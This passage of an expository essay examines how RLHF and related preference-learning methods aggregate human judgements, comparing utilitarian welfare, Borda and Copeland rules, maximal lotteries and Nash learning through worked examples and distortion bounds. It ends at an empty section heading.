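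Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use the population's average utility as the training target and cite Harsanyi's theorem as justification. But getting from the theorem to an equally weighted average requires a further decision about how much each person's units of utility count. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that uniform weights are a value judgement, like any other choice of weights.

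### Is the theorem about welfare at all?

Sen had a deeper objection, which the economist John Weymark later developed. VNM utilities describe a person's choices between lotteries, and nothing in the theorem connects them to how well the person's life is going. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that there is "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum the theorem shows social welfare to be. Weymark added that even the sum is a convention. The axioms concern only the order of lotteries, and if we represented the same preferences with a nonlinear transformation of the utilities, the formula would no longer be a plain sum.

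Suppose the numbers in Case 3 measure well-being and all five people are cautious, so their VNM utilities are the square roots of those numbers. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher for A (11.52, against 11.49 for B), but the sum of well-being is higher for B. A prioritarian who cares about the square root of well-being could accept all the theorem's premises and its conclusion while rejecting utilitarianism as Bentham understood it.

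Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by adding the independent concept that Sen found missing. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of well-being, and assume this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The ranking of riskless outcomes then has to follow both the sum of well-being and a weighted sum of VNM utilities. If people's well-being can vary independently enough, the two sums always agree only if each person's VNM utility is a straight-line function of their well-being. So the VNM utilities measure well-being after all, and anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

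Much depends on the assumption that the utilitarian can extend the ranking in this way. Suppose the same cautious people are each offered a choice between a well-being of 4 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 9. They all prefer the certain 4, since its square root is 2 and the average square root for the toss is only 1.5. But the toss has the higher expected well-being, 4.5, so a utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being would impose a gamble that everyone rejects. Fleurbaey and Mongin's premises rule out such a utilitarian. That seems reasonable if people's caution reflects what is good for them, and less so if it is a quirk of temperament. Fleurbaey and Mongin present their result as an answer to Sen's criticism rather than as a proof of utilitarianism, and it doesn't establish that everyone should get equal weight.

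Greaves questions whether there was ever a precise quantity that VNM utility could fail to measure. Before decision theory, she argues, words such as "well-being" did not settle whether one improvement in a life was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi offered a way to make the notion precise and then showed that, on this reading, the sum is correct. On her view, the dispute is about what "well-being" means, and a critic has to claim that we already grasp differences in well-being independently of choices under risk. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers another defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He concedes that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not accept it as an adequate normative argument.

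### Extreme preferences, inequality and vetoes

A common objection to the sum is that a few people with extreme preferences can dominate it. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of users gain 1 from an option and 30 per cent lose M. The average is 0.7 − 0.3M, which is negative once M exceeds about 2.3. They say standard reward learning gets this case wrong, because it can still favour the majority's option. But when gains and losses are summed, one person who loses 1,000 also outweighs 999 people who gain 1 each. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "utility monster" for a being whose enormous gains would oblige everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it.

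If the loss really is that large, perhaps because the answer would put someone in danger, it is defensible to let that loss decide the outcome. The worry is stronger when the number comes from a questionnaire. Capping everyone's scale limits the damage but also hides cases where someone truly has far more at stake.

The sum also doesn't depend on how utility is distributed. A total of 50 could mean 10 for each of five people, or 50 for one and nothing for the rest. Utilitarians reply that money and other resources usually do more for people who have little, so maximising the sum already favours spreading them. This reply doesn't apply to Case 3, where the utilities already account for this effect and maximising the sum still leaves two people with 1 each so that three can have 10 each.

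The egalitarian function has the opposite problem. Suppose one answer gives a million people a welfare of 1.1 each, and another gives one of them 1 and the other 999,999 people 10 each. The minimum and leximin both rank the first answer higher, so a gain of 0.1 for one person outweighs a loss of 8.9 each for everyone else.

The philosopher John Rawls defended the maximin principle by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who in society they would be. Harsanyi had earlier asked much the same question and reached the opposite answer. In Case 3, a person with an equal chance of being any of the five would expect 6.4 from answer B and 5.8 from A, so they should choose B under ordinary decision theory. Choosing A means acting as if one were certain to be in the worst position. Rawls's later work applied the principle to "primary goods" such as income and liberties rather than to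 utility, so this argument applies more directly to egalitarian welfare than to his theory of justice.

Nash welfare would pick the second answer in the million-person example, because multiplying almost everyone's utility by nine easily makes up for a 9 per cent loss to one person. But a person whose utility for an option is close to zero can effectively veto it. In Case 1, two people have a utility of 0 for B, so B's product is 0 and would stay 0 even if the other three gained a million units each. If we had placed the zero point one unit lower, those two people would each have a utility of 1, and B could win if the others gained enough.

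## When do Borda counts and welfare functions agree, and what is lost when they do not?

Utilitarian welfare is an average over people of how much they value an answer. The Borda score is an average over people too, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages something else: the percentile that the answer reaches in each person's own distribution of utilities. Write uᵢ(y) for person i's utility from answer y, and Fᵢ(t) for the share of competing answers that person i values below t, counting ties as half. Then

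$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big], \qquad \text{mean utility}(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i(y)\big]$$

The identity follows from the definition. For one person, the chance that y beats a randomly drawn competitor is the share of competitors that this person values less, and averaging over people gives the Borda score. Two of the five people rank A first (percentile 1) and three rank it in the middle (percentile ½), so its average is 0.7, as before.

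Percentiles discard how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as Case 2 from the previous section shows. Two people had utilities of 10, 9 and 8 for A, C and B, and three had 10, 1 and 0 for B, A and C. Percentiles turn both lists into 1, ½ and 0. Stretching everyone's utilities to a range of 0 to 10, as in that section, still leaves B ahead by 30 to 23. But percentiles also space the answers evenly, which moves A from near the bottom of the three people's scale to the middle. A then wins by 35 to 30 on the same scale.

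If the pool is large and a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve is S-shaped, so gains and losses at the extremes count for little. Improving an answer from average to one standard deviation above average raises its percentile by 34 points, but improving it from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only about 2.

Limiting each person's influence can protect others. In a population of n, nobody can shift the gap between two answers' Borda scores by more than 1/n, however strongly they feel, so the Borda count is safe from Nozick's utility monster. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but in their main example the extreme preferences deserve to win.

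### The Pell Grant example

A company trains an assistant for American high-school students applying to college and asks users which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't assign utilities to this example, so suppose that 20 per cent of students gain 10 from hearing about the grant and the other 80 per cent lose 1 from reading something irrelevant. Mentioning the grant raises mean utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80 per cent of students vote against it. A reward model can match the vote exactly when there are only these two answers to compare, and it then scores the answer without the grant about 1.39 higher. If the original model mentions the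 grant half the time, training with β = 1 cuts this to 20 per cent of the time, and training with β = 5 cuts it to about 0.1 per cent.

A more representative sample of students would not help unless it raised the low-income share above half, which would reverse the vote.

The votes would also be the same if low-income students gained 10,000, or only 3. Mentioning the grant raises mean utility only if they gain more than 4. At a gain of 3, it lowers mean utility by 0.2, and a utilitarian would side with the majority. Annotators who choose between two answers never state how much the grant helps a student who would otherwise miss it, so we can't determine from their votes whether the gain exceeds 4.

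### When the two orders coincide

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a positive result. Write each person's utility for an answer as the population's mean plus that person's deviation from it. If the deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, the Borda order is the order of mean utility. (The theorem also needs two deviations to have some chance of being nearly equal, which usual distributions satisfy.)

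To see why, suppose x has a higher mean than y. Then x's utilities have the same distribution as y's, only shifted upwards, so x beats any third answer at least as often as y does. In a direct comparison of x and y, their deviations from their means are equally likely to favour either one, so x's higher mean gives it more than half of the votes. Therefore x has the higher Borda score.

These conditions fit mistakes better than disagreement. Someone who misreads one answer may be no more likely to misread the next, but people's interests and values affect how they judge many answers. Some answers also divide people far more than others. In the Pell Grant example, everyone gets 0 from the answer without the grant, so nobody deviates from the mean. For the answer with the grant, 20 per cent of students are 8.8 above the mean and the rest are 2.2 below it.

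Voting theorists had already studied when the Borda count approximates a utilitarian choice in large electorates. If each person's utilities for m answers are independent draws, uniform between 0 and 1, then a person's lowest-ranked answer has an average utility of 1/(m + 1), the next 2/(m + 1), and so on up the ranking. Borda points also rise in equal steps, so they give the best possible estimate of total utility from the rankings alone. Robert Weber compared voting rules in this kind of setting in 1978. With full knowledge of the utilities, one could pick the answer with the highest total utility. In a large electorate, the Borda winner's average improvement over a random choice is a fraction √(m/(m + 1)) of that answer's, which is 87 per cent with three answers and 95 per cent with ten.

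In 2016, Marcus Pivato showed that if utilities satisfy certain statistical regularities, the Borda winner is very likely to be the utilitarian winner once the population is large enough. But when most answers are about equally good and a few are terrible, Borda points understate how bad the terrible ones are, because the points drop by the same amount at each rank.

### Right majorities, wrong winner

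Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean utility in every pair, but the Borda count still gets the order wrong. Errors like the Pell Grant result therefore don't require a majority that prefers the answer with the lower mean utility.

| Answer | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Mean utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
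| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40 and has more than twice Y's mean utility. Y still wins the Borda count because it beats Z by 90 to 10, although the people who prefer Y to Z gain only 1 unit of utility from getting Y instead. Majority rule would choose X here, but both it and the Borda count would fail in the Pell Grant example.

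A better method of processing the same labels can't solve the problem in general either. Suppose half of a population gains 3 from a new answer and the other half loses 1, so the answer raises mean utility by 1. In another population, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, so it lowers mean utility by 1. Both populations split evenly when they vote on the new answer. A method that uses only anonymous comparisons must therefore give the same result for both, which will be wrong for at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem holds even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of the same labels wouldn't help.

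### What inconsistent choices reveal

So far, everyone has always picked the answer they prefer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people choose with some randomness, and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities:

$$P(i \text{ picks } x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big)$$

The parameter η describes how closely people's choices follow their preferences. When η is close to 0, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick what they prefer. The overall vote in the Pell Grant example depends on η.

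| Sharpness η | Low-income students who pick the grant answer | High-income students who pick it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 48% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 27% | 42% |
| very large | 100% | 0% | 20% |

With η at 0.1, the grant wins because the low-income students clearly lean towards it, while the high-income students care so little that they choose almost at random. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences, so the grant's share of the vote is close to ½ plus η/4 times the difference in mean utility, and the option with the higher mean utility wins. As choices become sharper, the curve bends because the probability of voting for an option can't exceed 1, and a student who loses 1 becomes almost as certain to vote against the grant as a student who gains 10 is to vote for it.

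This requires the randomness to depend on the stakes. People who label carelessly whatever the question add noise without revealing anything about intensity.

Aouad and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of weights on people. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that differences in features are normally distributed. Standard reward learning then recovers a weighted average of people's utilities that gives the least weight to those whose choices are most predictable. Under their formula, a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, because once their utilities are large, doubling them roughly halves the person's weight. Compared with a person whose typical utility difference is 1, someone with preferences a hundred times as strong has about twice the influence. This result is milder than the paper's conclusion that standard reward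 learning ignores those who care most strongly.

### Distortion

No method can always find the answer with the highest mean utility. Distortion measures how far short a method can fall, as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable mean utility to the mean utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that in some population the method achieves only half the highest achievable mean utility.

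If people always pick what they prefer, the Borda count has no finite distortion. In the Pell Grant example, we could raise the low-income students' gain as far as we liked without changing a single vote. Gölz and colleagues show that random choices improve matters. With all utilities between 0 and 1, their bounds depend on the quantity

$$K = \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12}$$

which is the logistic curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and η. It measures how much the curve bends over the range that utilities can cover. The Borda count's distortion is at most K², and no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many answers.

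| Sharpness η | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for any rule (K) | Upper bound for Borda (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large η, K is close to η/2. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count's distortion then grows at least as fast as η, which is about twice the minimum, and the upper bound grows like η²/4. A rule that randomises between answers attains the minimum.

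The upper bound comes from trapping the curve between straight lines. Write ℓ for its average slope and U for mean utility. For any two answers,

$$\ell\,U(x) - \tfrac14 U(y) \;\le\; \frac{P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12}{\eta} \;\le\; \tfrac14 U(x) - \ell\,U(y)$$

Let W be the mean utility of the Borda winner, W* that of the best answer, and V the average over the comparison pool. Borda scores average ½ across the pool, so the winner scores at least ½. The right-hand inequality then gives V ≤ KW. The winner also scores at least as high as the best answer, so combining both inequalities gives W* ≤ KW + (K − 1)V. Substituting for V gives W* ≤ K²W. The factor K enters twice because Borda scores compare the winner and the best answer only through the pool.

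An example with a hundred possible answers, only one of which mentions the grant, illustrates the lower bound. Low-income students value that answer at 10 and the others at 0, while high-income students value it at 0 and the others at 1. With η at 0.5, the grant answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and a tiny adjustment to the group sizes makes it exactly half. The other 99 answers also beat each other half the time, because nobody prefers one of them to another. Every label is therefore equally likely to go either way, so a rule can only guess which answer mentions the grant. That answer has a mean utility of about 2, while the others have about 0.8. The ratio of 2.5 is close to the bound of 2.53 that applies when η times the utility range is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

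### Staying close to the original model

These bounds apply when training can move the system any distance from the original model. Real training limits that distance, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. They use a fixed limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and show that any solution of the usual version, which penalizes divergence instead, also solves a version with a fixed limit.

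Their construction has three answers, which we call D, E and F. We set η to 10. Nearly everyone has a utility of 0.1 for D, 0 for E and 1 for F, but one person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for E and 0 for the others. F is 30,000 times as common in the comparison pool as D or E, so the scores of D and E depend almost entirely on how often they beat F. Both nearly always lose to F, but the few people who prefer E raise its win rate to about 2.5 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for D, so E gets the higher score.

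This would do no harm if training could make the model produce F, which has the highest score and the highest mean utility. But suppose the original model never produces F and produces D and E half the time each. Training can then only shift the model between D and E, and with a loose enough limit the model produces only E. E's mean utility is 0.0002 and D's is about 0.1, so the loss is a factor of 500, compared with a bound of 25 without a limit.

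The construction depends on a large mismatch between the comparison pool and the original model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, as they would if developers drew the pairs from the model they were about to train. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, no bound in terms of η holds. The theory also covers Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues find it concerning that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

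### Worst cases and ordinary data

A distortion bound describes what can happen in the worst-case population but does not measure how common such populations are. In a population that meets the earlier conditions for agreement, the Borda winner is also the utilitarian winner, so the loss is zero even if η is large. A rule with a better guarantee can therefore do worse on a particular dataset.

The ratio also depends on where we set the zero point of utility. If we added 10 to everyone's utilities in the Pell Grant example, the means would rise from 2 and 0.8 to 12 and 10.8, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.1, although nobody's gains or losses had changed. We also can't estimate η from a dataset in which each person answers once, because an even split could come from sharp disagreement or from indifference. These bounds can help identify which features of a pipeline are dangerous, such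 as a mismatched comparison pool, but they are a poor forecast of how much welfare a particular system loses.

Aouad and colleagues come closer to ordinary data by simulating "digital twins", artificial users modelled on real people. Because the users are simulated, the researchers know their true utilities. Standard reward learning disagreed with the population's average utility on only 12 per cent of comparisons. But this figure counts every disagreement equally, and an assistant could be right about nearly everything else and still be wrong about the grant. Theorists haven't settled how pessimistic to be either. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, also co-written by Haghtalab, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

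### Asking richer questions

Ratings would avoid the problem in principle. If people reported utilities on a common scale, a model fitted by least squares would converge to the mean of the reports, because the mean minimizes the average squared error. But a common scale is hard to establish, so researchers have looked for other signals of preference intensity.

One option is to ask each person to compare the same answer with two different competitors. A single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but a second can help because people with strong views are more likely to make the same choice again. In the hundred-answer example, someone who picks the grant answer once picks it again against another competitor 62 per cent of the time. For an ordinary answer, the figure is 50 per cent, whichever two competitors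 it faces. The second comparison therefore shows which answer divides people, even though the overall vote is tied.

The 62 per cent figure doesn't show whether the grant answer is especially good or especially bad. It would be the same if 20 per cent of students hated the answer and the rest mildly liked it. A third question would help, because someone who has picked the grant answer twice picks it again 77 per cent of the time in the original case and 62 per cent of the time in the reversed one.

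Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues and Ge and colleagues proved more positive results for models in which utility is linear in an answer's features. Under further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in the population, so a developer could optimise any social welfare function. Halpern and colleagues also report that, in a model by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, asking people to choose the best of three answers gives essentially complete identification.

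All these results rely on an assumption to measure the intensity of preferences, either about how utility depends on an answer's features or about how randomness in people's choices depends on the stakes. The second assumption resembles Edgeworth's use of the smallest noticeable increment of happiness as a unit. If η is the same for everyone, a person who chooses more consistently must care more. But a careful annotator may be more consistent only because they make fewer mistakes, and the method would then give careful annotators extra weight.

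Response times can indicate the strength of a preference from a single comparison, since people tend to decide faster when they prefer one option strongly. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use them to predict a new person's preferences from a few examples. They prove that their model, a simplified one-layer transformer, can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited binary labels, and that adding response times removes the error. This result depends on the architecture, although they present it as a limit of binary labels. Unlimited labels from one person who follows the Bradley-Terry model determine that person's utilities up to a constant. The case for response times is stronger when each person answers only once or twice, but developers would still have to distinguish hesitation from delays caused by slow reading, long answers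 and interruptions.

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator needs no extra questions. It looks for the order that agrees with the most labels and counts every mistake equally, whereas standard training penalises confident mistakes more heavily. This is justified if deviations from mean utility are symmetric, because the majority in every pair then prefers the answer with the higher mean. In the digital-twin simulation, which did not impose symmetry, the estimator cut disagreement with average utility from 12 to 8 per cent.

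The symmetry has to hold across all answers at once. For every group whose utilities deviate from the mean in one way, an equally large group must deviate in exactly the opposite way. Symmetry on each answer separately isn't enough. Suppose three equal groups deviate by −1, 0 and 1 on one answer and by 0, 1 and −1 on another. The deviations on each answer are symmetric, but two of the three groups lean towards the second answer, and they can outvote the third even if the first answer has a slightly higher mean.

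The Pell Grant example isn't symmetric in either sense, because a few students gain a lot and many lose a little. The sign estimator therefore picks the option the 80 per cent prefer whenever most labels favour it. It also fails on Aouad and colleagues' example from the previous section, in which a minority's large loss outweighs the majority's small gain. With only two options, minimising the number of wrong labels and fitting a Bradley-Terry model both select the majority's choice.

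## What changes if majority verdicts should decide?

In the running example, the Borda count picks A, and the sum of the five people's utilities can favour A or B depending on how strongly they feel. Someone who thinks majorities should decide would choose B, however strongly each person feels, because B beats each of the other answers in a majority vote. An answer that does this is called the Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet criterion requires a rule to choose it whenever there is one.

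### The argument for the Condorcet winner

If a developer trains a system to answer A, a majority of the people it serves will prefer B. With a Condorcet winner, no majority prefers any one alternative. The Condorcet criterion also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, and C doesn't affect its choice between A and B. C does affect the Borda count, which would pick B by three votes to two without C but picks A when C is added, even though all five people prefer A to C.

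Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this reversal with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population with these preferences, using colours as the answers, and trained the model on them with RLHF. The trained model nearly always named the majority's favourite when it had two colours to choose from, but nearly always named the minority's when the third colour was added.

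Borda's defenders reply that a narrow majority can override strong objections from almost half the group. Suppose 100 people rank ten answers, with 51 placing B first and A second, and the other 49 placing A first and B last. B is the Condorcet winner. Choosing A instead would give 51 people an answer they ranked one place lower and 49 people an answer they ranked nine places higher, and the Borda count favours A by 849 points to 459.

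But the gap of nine places may be an accident of which answers are on the list, as it would be if the other eight were all paraphrases of A. If the eight are different, ranking B below all of them is decent evidence of a strong objection, and the case for Borda is much better.

### Majority cycles

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. Suppose three people have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
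|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. Whichever answer a collective ranking puts first, there is another answer that two of the three people prefer to it. Three of the six possible rankings contradict one majority verdict, and the other three contradict two.

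*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that if three groups hold these rankings, the cycle persists as long as each group makes up less than half of the population, so the groups don't need to be equal in size.

With an even split, every answer has a Borda score of 0.5, so the ideal reward model scores all three equally and training doesn't change the original model. But real samples are never perfectly balanced. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran RLHF on simulated data from this population, the resulting model named one arbitrary colour every time. A tiny difference in reward is enough to cause this if the penalty for diverging from the original model is weak. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the result also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, so the sampling of pairs can decide which answer ranks first.

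### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Keeping only the majority verdict on each pair replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. In the proof of the Borda theorem, an answer's average predicted chance of winning had to equal its average share of the votes. Majority labels replace each share with 1 or 0, so the average share becomes the fraction of majority contests that the answer wins. The rest of the proof still works, so the scores follow the Copeland order. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and call the method Copeland RLHF.

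In the running example, B wins two contests, A wins one and C wins none, so B comes first. In the three-person cycle each answer wins one, and they tie. (A Condorcet winner never loses under majority labels, so its score stays finite only with the small penalty on squared scores described earlier.)

The labels no longer distinguish a 51 per cent majority from a unanimous one. Training therefore pushes the model towards B over A as strongly as towards A over C, even though only three of the five people prefer B to A and all five prefer A to C.

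A majority of a few annotators may also differ from a majority of the population. Suppose a large population splits as our five people do, developers ask three randomly chosen members about each pair, and the reward model learns from many prompts with the same split. B gets the majority label against either competitor about 65 per cent of the time. A gets it 35 per cent of the time against B and always against C, which averages to 68 per cent, so A still ranks first. With five annotators per pair, B's average rises to 68 per cent and A's falls to 66, so B ranks first.

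The Copeland result also assumes that training can set each answer's score freely. For reward models that are linear in an answer's features, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the usual fit with a linear programme, which searches for parameters that satisfy a list of inequalities. Any solution ranks a Condorcet winner first, but the features may not allow a solution.

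### Maximal lotteries

Rather than break a cycle arbitrarily, we could choose among the answers at random. To find the right probabilities, imagine a game in which two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice. A random person then says which answer they prefer, and the player who named it wins a point from the other. The average payoff for naming y against z is the majority margin:

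$$M(y, z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$$

A maximal lottery is a random choice p that no opponent can beat on average:

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

Halpern and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn in the 1980s. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and there is normally only one unless there are ties. To check a lottery, one only needs to test it against opponents who always name the same answer.

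In the three-person cycle, every margin is 1/3. Suppose a lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its expected margin is (c − b)/3 against A, (a − c)/3 against B and (b − a)/3 against C. For the lottery not to lose on average to any answer, none of these margins can be negative, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, and the lottery picks each answer a third of the time.

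In the running example, always naming B gains 1/5 against A or C and breaks even against B. A lottery that ever picks A or C loses on average to an opponent who always names B. The maximal lottery therefore puts all its weight on B, and by the same argument it always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one.

Uneven cycles give less obvious results. Suppose 45 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery picks A 50 per cent of the time, C 40 per cent and B 10 per cent, even though C has the lowest Borda score. The lottery must not lose on average to any single answer. It includes some B to offset A's loss to C. But B loses to A by 40 points and C beats A by only 10, so the lottery needs four times as much C as B to avoid losing to A.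 Because the weights come from balancing these margins, they are a poor guide to how popular each answer is.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already chooses among answers at random, so it can play this game itself. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, each player is a whole language model. The chance that model π beats model π′ on a prompt is

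$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; z \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The method averages this over prompts and is designed to find the model that does best against its toughest opponent. For a single prompt, with a finite set of answers and no penalty for differing from the original model, the solution is the maximal lottery.

Developers can replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Its predictions can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a single score for each answer can't represent. Nobody can solve the game over every possible text, so developers approximate the solution through self-play, training the language model against answers from its own earlier versions. They usually also penalise both players for moving away from the original model.

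Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied a self-play method to their colour data. The trained model named the majority's favourite almost every time, with or without the third colour. When majority preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time. A model can therefore be trained to produce the maximal lottery over three one-word answers, but this is much harder when the options are all the essays it could write.

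Nash learning also has a good guarantee on distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable mean utility and the mean utility that a method delivers. The previous section gave a lower limit K, which is about η/2 when people's choices are sharp, for any rule that sees one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries attain this limit. The proof uses the same inequality as the bound for the Borda count. Let W be the lottery's mean utility and W* that of the best answer. The lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best answer, so

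$$0 \le \tfrac14 W - \ell\, W^*, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad W^* \le \frac{1}{4\ell}\,W = K\,W$$

A maximal lottery is compared directly with the best answer, so its bound is K, rather than K² as for the Borda count. When η is 10, the guarantee is a factor of 5 rather than 25.

The advantage is greater when training has to stay close to the original model. The best model within the limit is one of the permitted opponents, so the same proof gives the same bound, K. Gölz and colleagues show that this bound holds for any original model and any way of sampling pairs. In the previous section's example with answers D, E and F, RLHF chose E and lost a factor of 500. D beats E about 73 per cent of the time in a direct comparison, so Nash learning chooses D.

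So a utilitarian who has only pairwise comparisons has some reason to adopt a majority rule. But that reason concerns the worst case, and in Case 1 of the running example the Borda count selects the answer with the highest total utility while the maximal lottery does not.

### How common are majority cycles?

Cycles hardly ever occur in national elections. For *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys of 253 elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 respondents rated parties or candidates. They converted the ratings to rankings and found that a cycle left only one election without a Condorcet winner, Peru's 2011 presidential election. Five of the 8,099 sets of three options (0.06 per cent) formed a cycle, compared with about 9 per cent expected if voters ranked the options at random.

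Barbaro and Kurella suggest that this is because voters judge parties largely by their position on a left-right scale. If everyone prefers options closer to their own position on a single line, majorities can't form a cycle. An assistant's answers differ in length, tone, accuracy and politics, so the election figures may not apply to them.

Online polls produce a Condorcet winner less often than elections do. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 99.6 per cent of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 98.7 per cent of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6 per cent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may have had ties rather than cycles, and ties are more likely when few people vote.

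The closest evidence on AI output comes from *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics. It covers nine criteria, with 80 cases on each. The cycle rates were all at or below 21.1 per cent, the rate random rankings would produce, and four were significantly below it. *TASTE* takes this as evidence that designers share a weak common ordering and don't split into factions. A shared ordering is plausible, but low cycle rates can't rule out factions. The five people in the running example form two factions but produce no cycle, because whenever one faction is a majority, the majority verdicts follow its ranking.

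*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. With three people, any three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. Three hundred answers contain a hundred separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is over 99 per cent. But people's rankings aren't random, and a cycle among mediocre answers does no harm if some other answer beats them all.

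Some machine learning experiments use cyclic preferences that the researchers constructed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated on several criteria, and switches criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same approach. These experiments test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often people's preferences form one.

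None of these figures measures majority preferences between text answers. Typical training data can't be used to measure them because, according to Xiao and colleagues, each pair of answers usually gets at most one label.

### Does single labelling explain why RLHF works?

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why RLHF works so well in practice even though it can miss a Condorcet winner. They argue that it doesn't miss one with realistic data. They assume that exactly one person compares each pair of answers for each prompt. Every observed share is then 1 or 0, as with majority labels, so the scores follow the Copeland order and any Condorcet winner comes first.

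The theorem is correct, but it concerns the winner among the sampled labels, which may not be the population's majority choice. Suppose we draw one of our five people at random to label each pair. B beats A 60 per cent of the time and beats C 60 per cent of the time, while A always beats C. A therefore wins both its contests 40 per cent of the time and B only 36 per cent, and otherwise the three labels form a cycle. A reward model that always finds the winner among these labels would pick A more often than B. If the model also learns from many similar prompts, the sampling noise averages out and the scores return to the Borda order.

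The assumption also requires a label for every pair. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the analysis implicitly assumes uniform sampling. If annotators see some pairs more often than others, the number of contests an answer wins no longer determines its rank. In the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and if one person ranks them all, the Condorcet winner is that person's favourite.

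Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring a second labeller. If developers collect more than one label per pair, they recommend using the majority label. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't test whether systems that respect Condorcet winners perform better. RLHF's success has a simpler explanation. Halpern and colleagues note that it has done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and when people agree, all these rules pick the same answer.

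### What majority rule costs

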